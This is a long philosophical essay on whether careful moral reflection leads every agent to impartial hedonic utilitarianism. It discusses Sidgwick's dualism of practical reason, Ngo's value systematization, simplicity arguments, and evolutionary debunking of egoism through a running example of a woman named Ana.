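# Does systematic moral reflection lead to impartial hedonic utilitarianism?

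## What the convergence claim says

Utilitarianism is a family of moral theories on which people ought to promote everyone's well-being, giving equal weight to each individual's. The British philosophers Jeremy Bentham, John Stuart Mill and Henry Sidgwick developed its classical form, on which pleasure is the only thing good in itself and pain the only thing bad in itself. Some utilitarians are also drawn to the claim that an agent who keeps working to make its moral views coherent and simple will arrive at this theory, whatever it valued to begin with.

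Suppose Ana values honesty, her family, fairness and happiness, but these values often conflict. Her dying father asks whether her brother has forgiven him, and the brother hasn't. Her savings could pay for her daughter's music lessons or for medicine for a dozen strangers. So she tries to make her values fit together. She notices that nearly every lie she minds hurts somebody, and she comes to see honesty as a dependable way of sparing people misery. She comes to see fairness as a way of promoting happiness too, since the same amount of money does more for a poor person than for a rich one. She takes longer to reconsider her loyalty to her family, but other people have daughters too, and she can find no reason why her own should count for more. She ends up valuing only happiness, and valuing it equally whoever has it.

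Ana has systematized her values by treating her earlier ones as special cases of a simpler, broader one. She could have stopped at any point. For example, a lie that nobody ever discovers might still have bothered her, and she might have kept honesty as a duty in its own right. According to the convergence claim, stopping there would show a fault in her thinking (an inconsistency, an arbitrary exception, or too little thought), so a sufficiently reflective agent would continue until she reached impartial hedonic utilitarianism.

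### Five claims in one

That end point is impartial hedonic utilitarianism, and it is less simple than the word "happiness" suggests. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Consequentialism* divides the classical theory into eleven claims, most pairs of which are logically independent, so that a person can consistently accept some and reject others. A coarser division into five is enough for most purposes:

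1. An act is right or wrong because of its own outcome and nothing else.
2. The value of an outcome depends only on the welfare of the individuals in it.
3. Welfare is pleasure minus pain.
4. Equal amounts of welfare count equally, whoever has them.
5. The amounts add up to a total, and one ought to bring about the largest total available.

In symbols, let $p_i(a)$ be all the pleasure and $n_i(a)$ all the pain that individual $i$ will feel if the agent does act $a$. The agent ought to choose an act with the highest value of

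$$V(a) = \sum_i \big(p_i(a) - n_i(a)\big),$$

where the sum runs over every being that can feel pleasure or pain, of any species, now or later.

Each of the five claims has opponents who can accept the other four. Rule utilitarians reject the claim that an act's own outcome determines whether it is right. They hold that an act is right if it conforms to the rules whose general acceptance would produce the most welfare. If a simple rule of honesty would produce more welfare than a rule with exceptions for deathbeds, Ana should tell her father the truth, even if this one lie would do more good. Philosophers disagree about whether to call this view consequentialist. *Types of Utilitarianism*, a chapter of an online textbook, does not, while the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats it as an indirect form of consequentialism.

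The Cambridge philosopher G. E. Moore rejected the claim that only welfare matters. Under his "ideal utilitarianism", we should still produce the best outcome, but beauty and knowledge count as good alongside pleasure, so one outcome can be better than another even if nobody in it feels better. Preference utilitarians accept that only welfare matters, but think it consists of getting what one wants rather than pleasure. In *Value Theory*, Hurka describes a man who wants his co-workers' respect and believes he has it, while they ridicule him behind his back. His pleasures and pains are the same as if the respect were real, but on the preference utilitarians' theory of welfare his life goes worse. Claims 2 and 3 together make up hedonism, which Moore and the preference utilitarians both reject. It is the view that only pleasure is good in itself and only pain is bad in itself.

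Ethical egoists reject equal weight. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *History of Utilitarianism* notes that a consequentialist can hold that each person must promote only his or her own interests. In the formula, this multiplies every term but the agent's by zero. Prioritarians change the formula less, keeping everyone in the sum but giving a gain more weight the worse off its recipient is.

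The last claim combines adding welfare across individuals with maximizing the total, and people have objected to both. Some refuse to add across individuals, and hold that no number of mild headaches could be worse than one death. Average utilitarians add and then divide by the number of people. Suppose a country could have 10 million people at welfare level 8 or 15 million at level 6. The larger population has the greater total (90 million against 80 million) but the lower average. Satisficing utilitarians use the total but require only that an act produce enough welfare. *Types of Utilitarianism* gives the example of Sophie, who can save nobody, 999 people at great personal sacrifice, or 1,000 people at an even greater one. A strict maximizer has to call both saving nobody and saving 999 wrong, whereas a satisficer can call saving 999 right.

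What is good *for* Ana differs from what is good overall, and the summation sign assumes that the overall good is the sum of what is good for each person. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Value Theory* (2008) describes this view. Philippa Foot argued that talk of the overall good is shorthand for what is good for somebody or other. If she was right, there is no separate overall quantity for $V(a)$ to measure.

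The convergence claim has five parts, and an argument for one doesn't by itself support the others. Someone who was 80 percent confident in each part and treated them as independent should be only about 33 percent confident in the whole claim. In practice the parts are related, since a person drawn to one for its simplicity will probably like the others for the same reason.

### What counts as reflection, and whether there is a truth to find

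Most moral philosophers use some version of a method that John Rawls named reflective equilibrium. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium* describes it as the mutual adjustment of principles and judgments. A person starts with their considered judgments, the ones they make when informed, calm and without a stake in the answer. They then look for principles that would account for those judgments. Where the two conflict, they revise either one until the two agree, taking into account rival principles, arguments and background theories. If Ana adopts the principle that lies are wrong only when they hurt someone, but is still sure that an undetectable lie to her husband would be wrong, she is not yet in equilibrium. She can give up the principle or the judgment, and the method doesn't determine which.

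Rawls conceded that even one person might reach any of several equilibria, depending on their starting judgments and the course of their reflection. So reflective equilibrium alone gives no reason to expect convergence on anything. Defenders of the utilitarian end point tend to want stricter limits on which judgments count. In a review of *The Point of View of the Universe*, Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Peter Singer's 2014 defense of Sidgwick's utilitarianism, Schultz reports that the pair would like to abandon the method altogether. Singer objects that many considered judgments are emotional responses that evolved for circumstances that no longer exist. T. M. Scanlon, who defends the method, answers that it does not allow any class of considered judgments to be excluded in advance. Most objections to utilitarianism rest on the kind of judgments Singer would discount, so the dispute over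 where reflection leads is partly about which judgments it may use.

A separate question is whether there is anything for reflection to get right. Moral realists, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Realism* (2005), hold that moral claims purport to report facts and that some of them are true. Many realists add that these facts do not depend on what anyone thinks or feels, and this stronger version is the one that bears on convergence. The encyclopedia's *Moral Anti-Realism* illustrates the difference with a diamond, which is made of carbon whatever people think but is worth $1,000 only because people value it. Anti-realists deny that any moral facts are independent of people's attitudes in the way the diamond's composition is. Some hold that moral judgments express attitudes and are neither true nor false, some that the judgments purport to report facts but are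 never true, and others that moral facts exist but depend on human attitudes, as prices do.

Moral realism does not guarantee convergence, because everyone could be wrong about facts that don't depend on any mind. An anti-realist can still expect people to end up agreeing if their psychology is similar enough. The two views differ in how they explain disagreement that survives perfect reflection. If two agents reflect perfectly and still contradict each other on a moral question, realism implies that at least one of them is mistaken about an attitude-independent fact, whereas an anti-realist can say that neither has made an error.

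### Three kinds of convergence

Convergence happens when agents with different starting values reach the same values by reflection. The strong form of the claim is that all rational agents would converge, a more modest form is that human beings would, and a weak form is that agents would act the same way even if their beliefs differed. Any of these could be true even if reflection led to something other than utilitarianism.

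The strong form depends heavily on what "rational" means. Derek Parfit imagined a man who cares about his future in the normal way, except that he is indifferent to any agony that will fall on a future Tuesday. If being rational only requires consistency and skill at getting what one wants, this man may be perfectly rational, and so may many other agents with odd aims. For De Lazari-Radek and Singer, reason also includes the ability to reject arbitrary distinctions and to understand self-evident moral truths. This broader meaning makes the strong form easier to defend but risks making it true by definition, because an agent who never reached the utilitarian conclusion would count as less than fully rational for that reason alone.

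The convergence claim covers all rational agents, most of whom will never exist, so no survey could establish it. The relevant evidence is philosophical argument, and a clear description of a consistent, well-informed agent who settles on other values counts against the claim. Sinhababu's *Naturalistic Arguments for Ethical Hedonism* makes a similarly broad claim that moral truth is the same for every possible being that can have moral feelings, and that goodness is pleasure. But his claim concerns how all such beings *should* feel, so it could be true even if nobody ever converged. He grants that actual humans differ dramatically in what pleases them.

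Whether humans converge is a question for psychology and history. They could converge because they share a nervous system and an evolutionary past, without moral truth playing any part. The relevant evidence is what people believe after long reflection, how moral opinion has changed over the centuries, and whether people's final views depend on how they reached them. On the last question, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites an experiment by Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2015) in which the order and framing of cases swayed professional philosophers' judgments, and expertise did not reduce the effect. This is weak evidence against human convergence, since such experiments test people early in their thinking and the claim is about the views they hold at the end.

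Some moral realists trace much ordinary moral disagreement to disagreement about non-moral facts, which better information would remove. Sinhababu, in *The epistemic argument for hedonism*, thinks that moral beliefs often cause the factual ones instead. For example, people who already believe that men should rule women readily accept that women are less rational. If he is right, better information will resolve less moral disagreement than these realists hope.

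Agents might also agree in action while disagreeing in belief. The later Rawls hoped for an "overlapping consensus" in which utilitarians, Kantians and religious believers endorse the same liberal political principles, each for their own reasons. One can test for this kind of agreement by comparing what the different views recommend in particular cases, but the result depends heavily on which cases one chooses. Almost all utilitarians advise people to follow familiar rules in daily life instead of calculating consequences. After her conversion, Ana would still tell the truth to nearly everyone and would probably still pay for some music lessons, so her neighbours could watch her for years without learning that her values had changed. Disagreement is easier to see in unusual cases. If a surgeon could save five patients by secretly killing a sixth for his organs, with no bad side effects, the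 utilitarian formula favours the killing, but most people find it abominable.

### Who defends the claim and who denies it

Few philosophers have defended all of these claims together. In *The Methods of Ethics* (1874), Sidgwick, who was a hedonist, argued for the utilitarian principle from general principles that he took to be self-evident. But he admitted that he could not show universal benevolence to be more rational than self-interest, so he did not establish the fourth conjunct. He did not predict convergence either. Schultz remarks that Sidgwick was never optimistic about persuading most people to adopt the impartial point of view.

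De Lazari-Radek and Singer come closest to defending impartial hedonic utilitarianism in full. They defend act utilitarianism and argue that the impartial standpoint belongs to a rational being in a way that the egoist's does not. They are more tentative about hedonism, which they adopt as the most plausible alternative if no desire theory proves satisfactory, and about maximizing total utility, which they accept while granting that it has a deeply counterintuitive consequence. Singer had earlier defended a preference theory, so his change of view is a small example of reflection leading towards hedonism. Sinhababu defends less of the view, but with more confidence. He argues for hedonism, which he concedes is counterintuitive, and says that it yields utilitarianism only when combined with suitable principles about consequences and aggregation.

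Parfit is the most awkward opponent of the claim for its defenders, because he also believed that careful moral thought converges. In *On What Matters* (2011) he argued that Kantian ethics, Scanlon's contractualism and rule consequentialism lead to the same theory, which does not include act utilitarianism. Bernard Williams and Annette Baier objected to building systematic moral theories at all. Hurka, by contrast, agrees that a theory should unify its values where it can, and he calls hedonism the simplest theory of value. But as a pluralist, he thinks that several basic values, including knowledge and achievement, cannot be reduced to one, and he denies that greater unity could justify ignoring a value that seems compelling on reflection.

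## How reflection makes values simpler, and what simplicity selects

Hurka would not give up a compelling value for the sake of unity, but Ana gave up several. Richard Ngo's *Value systematization* (2023) tries to explain why someone would. Ngo, an AI researcher, wrote it mainly to think about how AI systems might change their goals, but he starts with humans. He calls what Ana did "value systematization". He defines a value as something an agent wants for its own sake, such as freedom or love. A strategy is only a means, and the agent will usually drop it once it stops being useful. Systematizing can turn a value into a strategy, as it did with Ana's honesty, and Ngo notes that someone for whom honesty has become a strategy might start lying whenever a lie would help.

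Ngo compares reflection on values to the history of science. Physicists came to see Newton's mechanics as a special case of general relativity, and biologists came to see most animal behaviour as a collection of traits that raise genetic fitness. Scientists trade simplicity off against fit with the data. An agent reflecting on its values has no data in that sense, so Ngo replaces fit with conservatism, the pull towards keeping the values one already has. The analogy is weakest here. Mercury's orbit doesn't depend on what physicists think, so a theory that predicts the wrong orbit has failed. But if Ana stops minding undetected lies, her new theory fits her new values perfectly, and it is hard to say what she has got wrong unless there is a moral truth she has missed.

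Utilitarianism is Ngo's clearest example of the process. Utilitarians start with much the same moral intuitions as everyone else but end up caring mainly about maximizing welfare, a goal that covers many of those intuitions and gives clear answers where the intuitions gave none. They must also accept many conclusions that most people find repugnant. Ngo infers that the theory appeals mostly to people who care about simplicity far more than conservatism. Similarly, according to *Arguments for Utilitarianism*, a chapter of a pro-utilitarian textbook, people with a taste for systematic theorizing are more likely to accept the theory than people who stay close to common sense, and no neutral rule settles which of them is right. One commenter on Ngo's post rejected the example, comparing utilitarianism to the theory that the universe is an infinite jumble of random stuff, which is simpler than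 modern physics but gets nearly everything wrong.

Most systematizing stops much sooner. Ngo mentions people whose many separate worries about damage to nature merge into environmentalism, and people whose childhood wish to win games grows into a wish for large achievements. Neither change leads toward utilitarianism. Values can also become narrower, which he calls concretization. A person may at first care about friendship in general and over the years come to care mainly about four particular friends.

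People also don't systematize everything. Hardly anyone feels a need to unify their tastes in food, and Ngo thinks the urge is strongest in morality. Even there, it may not be strong in everyone. In a discussion of his post, *Morality seems like the domain where humans have the strongest instinct*, a commenter quotes the psychologist Jonathan Haidt, who told twelve groups of people stories about harmless violations of taboos. In one, a man has sex with a dead chicken and then eats it. Students at the University of Pennsylvania were the only group in which a majority (73 percent) could tolerate this. Working-class adults a few blocks away often couldn't see why Haidt was asking them for a reason why it was wrong. So the urge to bring morality under one principle may be partly a habit of educated Westerners. The students' principle was that people may do what they like if nobody else gets hurt.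 That isn't utilitarian either, since it leaves a person free to do very little good.

### Why replace values that already work?

Suppose an agent values X, Y and Z for their own sake, and then discovers a simpler value, W, that generates all three. A commenter on Ngo's post asked why the agent would switch to W, since learning that X, Y and Z have a common source doesn't make it care about the source. It might use W as a shortcut when it has to decide quickly, but it would keep checking that the shortcut still served X, Y and Z. Someone who loves Alice and Bob might work to improve the whole economy because they live in it, and an ideal agent would never forget that it was doing this for Alice and Bob. Humans do forget, and the commenter suspects that people who move from an ethics of duties to utilitarianism have often thought in large categories for so long that they now care about the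 categories.

Ngo replied that unsystematized values are underdefined. A person who has only a set of duties has no procedure for choosing between them when they conflict, and may not be sure what each duty covers, such as what counts as a lie. His example is the trolley problem, in which a runaway trolley will kill several people unless someone intervenes. Many people who believe in duties say it is right to pull a lever that diverts the trolley but wrong to push a man onto the tracks to stop it. They also say it makes no moral difference whether one acts with a lever or with one's hands. According to Ngo, an agent facing such a conflict can keep its old values, which will then make less sense, or simplify them, which will change them a great deal.

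The commenter answered that people with conflicting duties hesitate but still act, as though they had added up the strength of the duties on each side and gone with the larger total. Ngo objected that the outcome then depends on the exact weights, which the duties don't specify. Other commenters asked why one shouldn't just follow whichever value feels stronger at the time, or add a special rule for each kind of conflict, as chess players learn exceptions to their early maxims.

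These replies limit what Ngo's argument can establish. He is right that an agent with several values needs some way of ranking them, but a ranking with ten exceptions is still well defined. To prefer W, the agent has to like simplicity for its own sake and, as the commenter pointed out, like it more than the values it would be giving up.

Values can also be underdefined without being wrong. Ana did not know whether to tell her dying father the truth, because honesty and kindness conflicted and she had no way to weigh them. But she was quite sure that an undetectable lie to her husband would be wrong. Utilitarianism would settle the question about her father, but it would also reverse her judgment about her husband. Ngo's argument explains why she looked for an answer about her father, but gives her no reason to change her mind about her husband.

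His argument works better when a value rests on a confused concept. Suppose a man cares about the purity of his bloodline and then learns some genetics. He may find that no clear line separates his family from anyone else's, so what he cared about was always too vague to protect. He can't simply keep his old value. To turn Ana into a utilitarian this way, one would have to show that honesty and loyalty are also confused concepts.

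### Are simpler moral theories more likely to be true?

If reflection alone doesn't push Ana all the way, perhaps a good argument should. The argument from simplicity to hedonic utilitarianism needs three premises:

1. Other things being equal, the simpler of two moral theories is more likely to be true, or at least better to adopt.
2. Hedonic utilitarianism is so simple that this makes up for the considered judgments it contradicts.
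3. No other theory does as well on simplicity and considered judgments together.

Michael Zhao's *Can Moral Anti-Realists Theorize?* gives a probabilistic defense of the first. Injuring people, breaking promises and failing to return kindness all seem wrong. A pluralist explains this with a separate duty for each. A unifier says they are all wrong for the same reason, perhaps because they cause suffering. If there are $n$ possible duties, each of which may or may not be real, the pluralist's hypothesis allows $2^n$ patterns of moral fact. If a single feature settles everything and there are $m$ candidates for it, the unifier's hypothesis allows only $m$ patterns. With 10 duties and 20 features, the actual pattern has a probability of 1/1,024 on the pluralist's hypothesis and 1/20 on the unifier's. The facts therefore favour the unifier by about 51 to 1, so the pluralist's view must initially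 be about 51 times as plausible for the two to end up equally probable.

This assumes that the single principle fits every fact and that people know the facts. Zhao relaxes both assumptions, since people have only fallible judgments. Suppose each of the ten judgments has a 90 percent chance of being correct, and the other 19 features fit them badly. The odds favour a principle that matches all ten by about 18 to 1. If it contradicts one, its lead falls to 2 to 1, and if it contradicts two, the odds favour the pluralist by more than 4 to 1. With judgments this reliable, a theory can't contradict many of them and still win on simplicity.

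Zhao points out that someone who distrusts ordinary judgments will find it easier to contradict them. But distrust also weakens the case for unity, because those judgments are the evidence that the single principle explains. If they were no better than coin tosses, they would favour neither side. The pluralist can also reject how the calculation treats pluralism. W. D. Ross, a leading pluralist, thought the basic duties were self-evident. He would not have agreed that, before looking at any cases, injuring people was as likely to be permissible as wrong.

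*A Defense of Basic Prudential Hedonism* (Nelson 2020) also defends simplicity, but only for the part of utilitarianism that says what makes a life go well. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Simplicity* distinguishes theories with few principles from theories that posit few kinds of thing, and Nelson relies on the number of principles. Hedonists accept that love and knowledge exist, like everyone else, so their theory posits no fewer kinds of thing. A pluralist can add, as *Parsimony in Theories of Welfare* (2021) suggests, that once we have accepted one kind of thing as good for people, accepting others may not count against a theory.

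Nelson therefore compares theories by counting their claims. Hedonism makes two claims about what is good for a person: all pleasures are good, and nothing else is. A theory that adds autonomy makes three: all pleasures are good, all autonomy is good, and nothing else is. If each claim is equally probable, the theory with fewer claims is more likely to be true. For example, if each claim independently has an 80 percent chance of being true, hedonism has a 64 percent chance and the theory that adds autonomy has about a 51 percent chance.

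But the claims can't all be equally probable. If nothing but pleasure is good, then nothing but pleasure and autonomy is good. The second claim is true whenever the first is, and also when pleasure and autonomy are both good and nothing else is. Giving the two claims the same probability therefore gives this last case, which is the rival pluralist theory, a probability of zero. So Nelson's assumption rules out pluralism from the start. However, he uses simplicity only as a tiebreaker, when all else is equal.

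Both defenses assume that there is a moral truth for a simple theory to be closer to. If there is none, not even one that depends on human attitudes, Zhao finds no good reason to prize simplicity so highly. Simple theories are not always easier to use, since most people judge everyday cases without effort, while a utilitarian may have to work out the consequences of dozens of possible acts. Some philosophers think it unfair to draw moral distinctions that no deeper distinction explains, but explanations have to stop somewhere, and even a utilitarian treats the difference between producing the most good and producing less as basic. The remaining reason is personal taste, as when the philosopher Jonathan Bennett said that he wanted general principles because he wished to be "whole and interconnected". Zhao doubts that such a wish entitles anyone to condemn people who don't share it. An agent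 who has no taste for simplicity and believes in no moral truth would therefore have little reason to move towards utilitarianism.

### What is a considered judgment worth?

Even if simplicity counts in a theory's favor, it has to outweigh the judgments we give up for it. Suppose a theory's score is its number of principles plus $w$ for every considered judgment it overturns, and the theory with the lowest score is best. Say hedonic utilitarianism has 1 principle and overturns 4 of Ana's judgments, preference utilitarianism has 1 and overturns 3, and a pluralist list has 5 and overturns none. These numbers are invented, but the fourth judgment that hedonic utilitarianism overturns could be that the man whose co-workers secretly ridicule him is worse off than he thinks, which a preference utilitarian can accept and a hedonist can't. The scores are then $1 + 4w$, $1 + 3w$ and $5$.

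| Value of $w$ | Hedonic utilitarianism | Preference utilitarianism | Pluralist list |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 3 | 2.5 | 5 |
| 1 | 5 | 4 | 5 |
| 1.5 | 7 | 5.5 | 5 |

Hedonic utilitarianism beats the list only when $w$ is below 1, that is, when Ana would give up more than one considered judgment to get rid of one principle. It loses to preference utilitarianism at every positive value of $w$, because the two have the same number of principles but hedonic utilitarianism overturns one more judgment. At $w = 0$ they tie, because Ana gives her judgments no weight.

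This doesn't make preference utilitarianism the better theory. If we started from different judgments, hedonic utilitarianism might overturn fewer of them and be the better fit. A hedonist could also follow Singer and argue that some of the four judgments shouldn't count. That may be a good argument, but it depends on how reliable the judgments are, not on simplicity.

The value of $w$ is disputed. For a moral realist, $w$ is meaningful because it should depend on how reliable considered judgments are and how likely the moral truth is to be simple. For anti-realists, as Zhao points out, there is no such common scale for weighing simplicity against considered judgments, and it's unclear why anyone should choose one value of $w$ over another.

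A very low $w$ doesn't help utilitarians either. A commenter on Ngo's post remarked that the simplest values are no values. A theory with no principles that overturns all 20 of Ana's considered judgments would have a total of $20w$, the lowest in the table once $w$ falls below 1/17. Ana reaches either kind of utilitarianism only if she cares enough about her old judgments to keep some values, but not enough to keep the list.

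### Many theories have one principle

Simplicity favours theories with a single principle, but it does not determine which one. Egoism, which Sidgwick could not show to be irrational, needs no sum over individuals. Someone who wants only to minimize suffering still sums over individuals but leaves out pleasure, minimizing $\sum_i n_i(a)$. Both formulas are shorter than the hedonic utilitarian's, and the preference utilitarian's is about the same length. Kantians also derive everything from one principle, the categorical imperative.

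Nelson runs into the same difficulty when he compares theories of welfare, because he excludes two rivals for reasons that may be good but don't concern simplicity. A theory on which some things are bad for people and nothing is good could be simpler than his own. He excludes it because it implies that a life can improve only by getting worse more slowly. He grants that a theory on which satisfying any desire is good might be as simple as hedonism, but he excludes it because he thinks it contradicts itself.

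Even the number of principles in a theory depends on the language used to state it. Nelson imagines a philosopher who invents the word "plautonomy" for anything that is either pleasure or autonomy. The theory that pleasure and autonomy are both good then needs only two claims: all plautonomy is good, and nothing else is. In a language with words for autonomy and plautonomy but none for pleasure, hedonism needs three claims. One can object that pleasure is a real category and plautonomy is not, but Nelson admits he doesn't know how to establish which categories are real.

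Ngo reaches a similar conclusion with a different argument. He thinks a value is simple for an agent if the agent can state it with the concepts it already uses to predict the world. He notes that it would be bizarre to value doing what God wants without believing in any gods. But he adds that a simple value may take complicated plans to pursue. A utilitarian has one aim but has to model how pursuing it affects everyone, so it isn't clear that her mind as a whole is any simpler than it was.

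Two agents could therefore care equally about simplicity and still find different values simple. Ana uses the word "pleasure" for relief, amusement and the taste of chocolate. An agent that had never grouped these together could only state hedonism as a list of such experiences.

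## Impartiality and Sidgwick's dualism of practical reason

Egoism is at least as simple as utilitarianism, so an agent who systematized its values purely for simplicity could end up caring only about itself. Rational egoists hold that each agent has most reason to promote its own good. Answering them requires an argument that other people's good gives an agent as strong a reason to act as its own good does. Sidgwick gave the classic version of this argument in *The Methods of Ethics*, but concluded that it did not refute the egoist.

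### Sidgwick's tests and his axioms

Sidgwick wanted moral principles that anyone who understood them could see to be true. He knew that people often mistake other things for this kind of insight. A strong feeling can pass for it, and so can a rule we have heard since childhood. Most people can tell at a glance what is polite, for example, but etiquette rests on nothing except custom. Sidgwick therefore set four conditions for trusting a principle that seems self-evident:

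1. Its terms are clear and precise.
2. It still seems self-evident after careful reflection.
3. It is consistent with the other principles that seem self-evident.
4. Nobody denies it whose judgment we have as much reason to trust as our own.

Sidgwick thought everyday moral rules failed this test. Almost everyone agrees that people should keep their promises, but those who accept this vague rule disagree about whether a promise binds someone who made it under threat or because the other person hid an important fact. Once all the exceptions are written in, the rule no longer looks self-evident.

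Three principles that were more abstract did better. According to Sidgwick's axiom of justice, if it is right for A to treat B in a way that would be wrong for B to treat A, the reason must be some relevant difference in their natures or circumstances, not merely that they are two different people. His axiom of prudence is that people should care equally about every part of their own lives. Ana may prefer a pleasure today to a greater one next year if she doubts that the later one will come, but not just because today's comes sooner. His axiom of benevolence is that each person should give anyone else's good as much weight as their own, unless it is smaller, less certain or harder to bring about.

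Sidgwick derived benevolence from two claims. The first is that nobody's good matters more than anybody else's "from the point of view (if I may say so) of the Universe". A person could accept this without being moved to act, because she could still ask why the universe's point of view should matter to her. The second claim is that a rational being should aim at good in general and not merely at a part of it. This claim gives her a reason to act, and egoists reject it.

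Sidgwick modelled benevolence on prudence. Let $g_i(t)$ be the good in person $i$'s life at time $t$. Then the good of the person's whole life, and the good of everyone together, are

$$G_i = \sum_t g_i(t), \qquad G = \sum_i G_i.$$

Under Sidgwick's axioms, a prudent person gives every moment of their life equal weight when adding up their own good, and a benevolent person gives everyone equal weight when adding up the good of all. Sidgwick assumed that different people's goods can be added together, which the economist John Harsanyi later tried to prove, partly by imagining an impartial observer. The axioms don't specify what is good. Sidgwick saw no logical connection between prudence and the view that only pleasure is good, and he argued for hedonism separately.

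As evidence that ordinary people accept benevolence, Sidgwick imagined asking a "plain man" whether it would be morally right to pursue his own happiness at the cost of someone else's greater happiness, when nobody else would gain. He expected the man to say no without hesitating. But an egoist could also say no, because he might agree that the act is immoral and still think it the rational thing to do.

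### Why the egoist can refuse

Sidgwick had an argument against the egoist who says that his own happiness is good absolutely, as part of what makes the world good. This egoist has to explain why happiness should be good only when it is his. But Sidgwick admitted that an egoist can avoid making this claim. The egoist can say only that he has reason to pursue his own happiness and that everyone else has reason to pursue theirs. Since he makes no exception for himself, he also satisfies the axiom of justice.

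Sidgwick saw some merit in this egoist's position. The distinction between Ana and the stranger is real and fundamental. She will live only her own life, so she is concerned with how it goes in a way that she isn't concerned with his. Sidgwick did not see how anyone could prove that this distinction makes no fundamental difference to what she has reason to do. He also said that someone who finds benevolence self-evident may still think it irrational to sacrifice their own happiness, and he held this view himself. Self-interest and universal benevolence both seemed rational to him, and he could find no way to decide between them. He called this the dualism of practical reason.

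The dualism would not be a problem if duty and self-interest never conflicted. A god who rewarded benevolent people after death would ensure that they didn't, and Schultz reports that Sidgwick spent much of his life on parapsychology, hoping to find evidence for some such religion. He never found proof. Sidgwick concluded that when duty and self-interest plainly conflict, reason is "divided against itself", and the stronger non-rational impulse determines what the person does. His own third condition makes the problem worse, because it implies that if two seemingly self-evident principles contradict each other, at least one of them is wrong as it stands.

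### Keeping 10 or giving 30

Suppose Ana can keep 10 units of welfare for herself, or give them up so that a stranger gains 30. The choice affects nobody else, and she will get nothing in return.

| Principle | What Ana should do | What would change the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Justice | Keep or give, provided she thinks the stranger should do the same in her place | A relevant difference between her and the stranger |
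| Prudence | Not value the 10 any less because they come later | Doubt about whether they will come |
| Rational egoism | Keep the 10 | A later return of more than 10 |
| Universal benevolence | Give the stranger the 30 | A less than one in three chance that the stranger would get them |

Prudence is only about how she should weigh one part of her life against another, so it doesn't require her to keep the 10. People often confuse it with egoism, which adds the claim that no other life counts.

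Coherence doesn't settle the matter, because Ana can be consistent while giving her own welfare any weight. Suppose she multiplies it by $k$ and adds the stranger's. Keeping scores $10k$ and giving scores 30, so she should give if $k$ is below 3 and keep if it is above. At $k = 1$ she is fully impartial, and as $k$ grows she gets closer to egoism. At $k = 5$ she would keep the 10 if the stranger stood to gain 30, but give it up if the stranger stood to gain 60. She can apply this rule consistently in every case and agree that everyone else should count their own welfare five times too.

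The value $k = 5$ is arbitrary, and that may be a good reason for Ana to change it. But this reason may not favor impartiality over egoism, since an egoist gives other people no weight at all and so doesn't need an arbitrary number either.

Asking what would happen if everyone were an egoist doesn't help. Suppose the stranger has the same choice about Ana. If both give, each ends up with 30, and if both keep, each ends up with 10. Two egoists therefore do worse than two benevolent people. But whatever the stranger does, Ana is 10 better off if she keeps (40 instead of 30 if he gives, 10 instead of 0 if he doesn't). She can consistently think that each of them has most reason to keep, while hoping that he gives anyway.

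Perhaps Ana doesn't have to choose between the two principles. Crisp (2016) points out in *Rossian Pluralism, Egoism, and Pleasure* that Sidgwick never considered treating both as reasons that can outweigh each other, depending on the case. De Lazari-Radek and Singer object that such a dualism undermines morality, because it can be rational to do something wrong. Crisp replies with a version in which benevolence nearly always wins, except when someone would have to make a huge sacrifice to give trivial benefits to a great many people who are already much better off. On this view, Ana would have to give up her 10 units, and most people would have to make the same sacrifices most of the time as they would under utilitarianism. A reflective person could coherently settle on this view, although it isn't quite impartial.

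### Can evolution break the tie?

If both principles seem self-evident, perhaps we can find out which is an illusion by asking why each seems self-evident. De Lazari-Radek and Singer (2012) tried this in *The objectivity of ethics and the unity of practical reason*. They offered a debunking argument, which is an argument that a belief's origin gives no reason to think it true. They thought an evolutionary explanation debunks egoism but not universal benevolence.

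They started from the work of the philosopher Sharon Street, who had used evolution to argue against moral realism as a whole. Natural selection has shaped what people value. Street suggests that if we had evolved to be more like lions, we would be more willing to accept the killing of other parents' young. Darwin had similarly said that if we lived as bees do, mothers would think it their duty to kill their fertile daughters. In her "Darwinian dilemma", Street asks moral realists how natural selection is related to the moral truth.

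Street argues that moral realists must explain how natural selection's influence on our values relates to the moral truth. If they say it is unrelated, then selection could have pushed our values in any direction, it would be a remarkable coincidence if our values matched the truth, and most of our moral judgments are unjustified. If they say instead that selection favoured people who grasped the moral truth, they have to explain how grasping it helped anyone to survive and have children. It is more plausible scientifically that people came to value their children because those who did raised more of them, whether or not the value was correct. Street concludes that there are no moral truths independent of our attitudes, since she thinks that we know some moral truths and that realism would make this impossible.

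De Lazari-Radek and Singer accept much of this. They allow that many rules of common-sense morality are products of evolution and have no claim to objective truth. But they think evolution also gave us a general ability to reason, because reasoning solves practical problems. People can use that ability on questions with no bearing on survival, such as those of advanced physics, and they can use it to see that one person's good matters as much as another's. Applied to the dualism, their argument runs:

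1. If a process that doesn't track the truth explains why an intuition seems right, we have reason to doubt the intuition.
2. Evolution explains why egoism and partiality towards family seem right, because people who looked after themselves and their children left more descendants.
3. Evolution does not explain why universal benevolence seems right, since it can require sacrifices for strangers and even for other species. Our ability to reason explains it instead.
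4. So where benevolence conflicts with egoism or partiality, we should trust benevolence.

They add the first premise to Sidgwick's tests. They say such an explanation would cast doubt on an intuition without showing it to be false. If they are right, Ana should give the stranger the 30. Natural selection would have made her want to keep the 10 whether or not she had good reason to.

### Does evolution explain egoism?

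The second premise groups egoism with partiality towards family, but natural selection would affect them differently. It favours people who pass on their genes, and an egoist will do nothing for his children unless he benefits from it.

Hooker (2016), in *Wrongness, Evolutionary Debunking, Public Rules*, imagines a man named Jack who is too old to father more children. He can help himself, his very elderly mother or his 33-year-old daughter, and his mother would benefit by far the most. According to common-sense morality, he should help his mother, and according to egoism, he should help himself, but he would best spread his genes by helping his daughter. Hooker doesn't find egoism attractive, but he concludes that evolution gives no good explanation of why anyone believes it. He doesn't think evolution fully explains common-sense morality either, since most people think Jack should help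 his mother.

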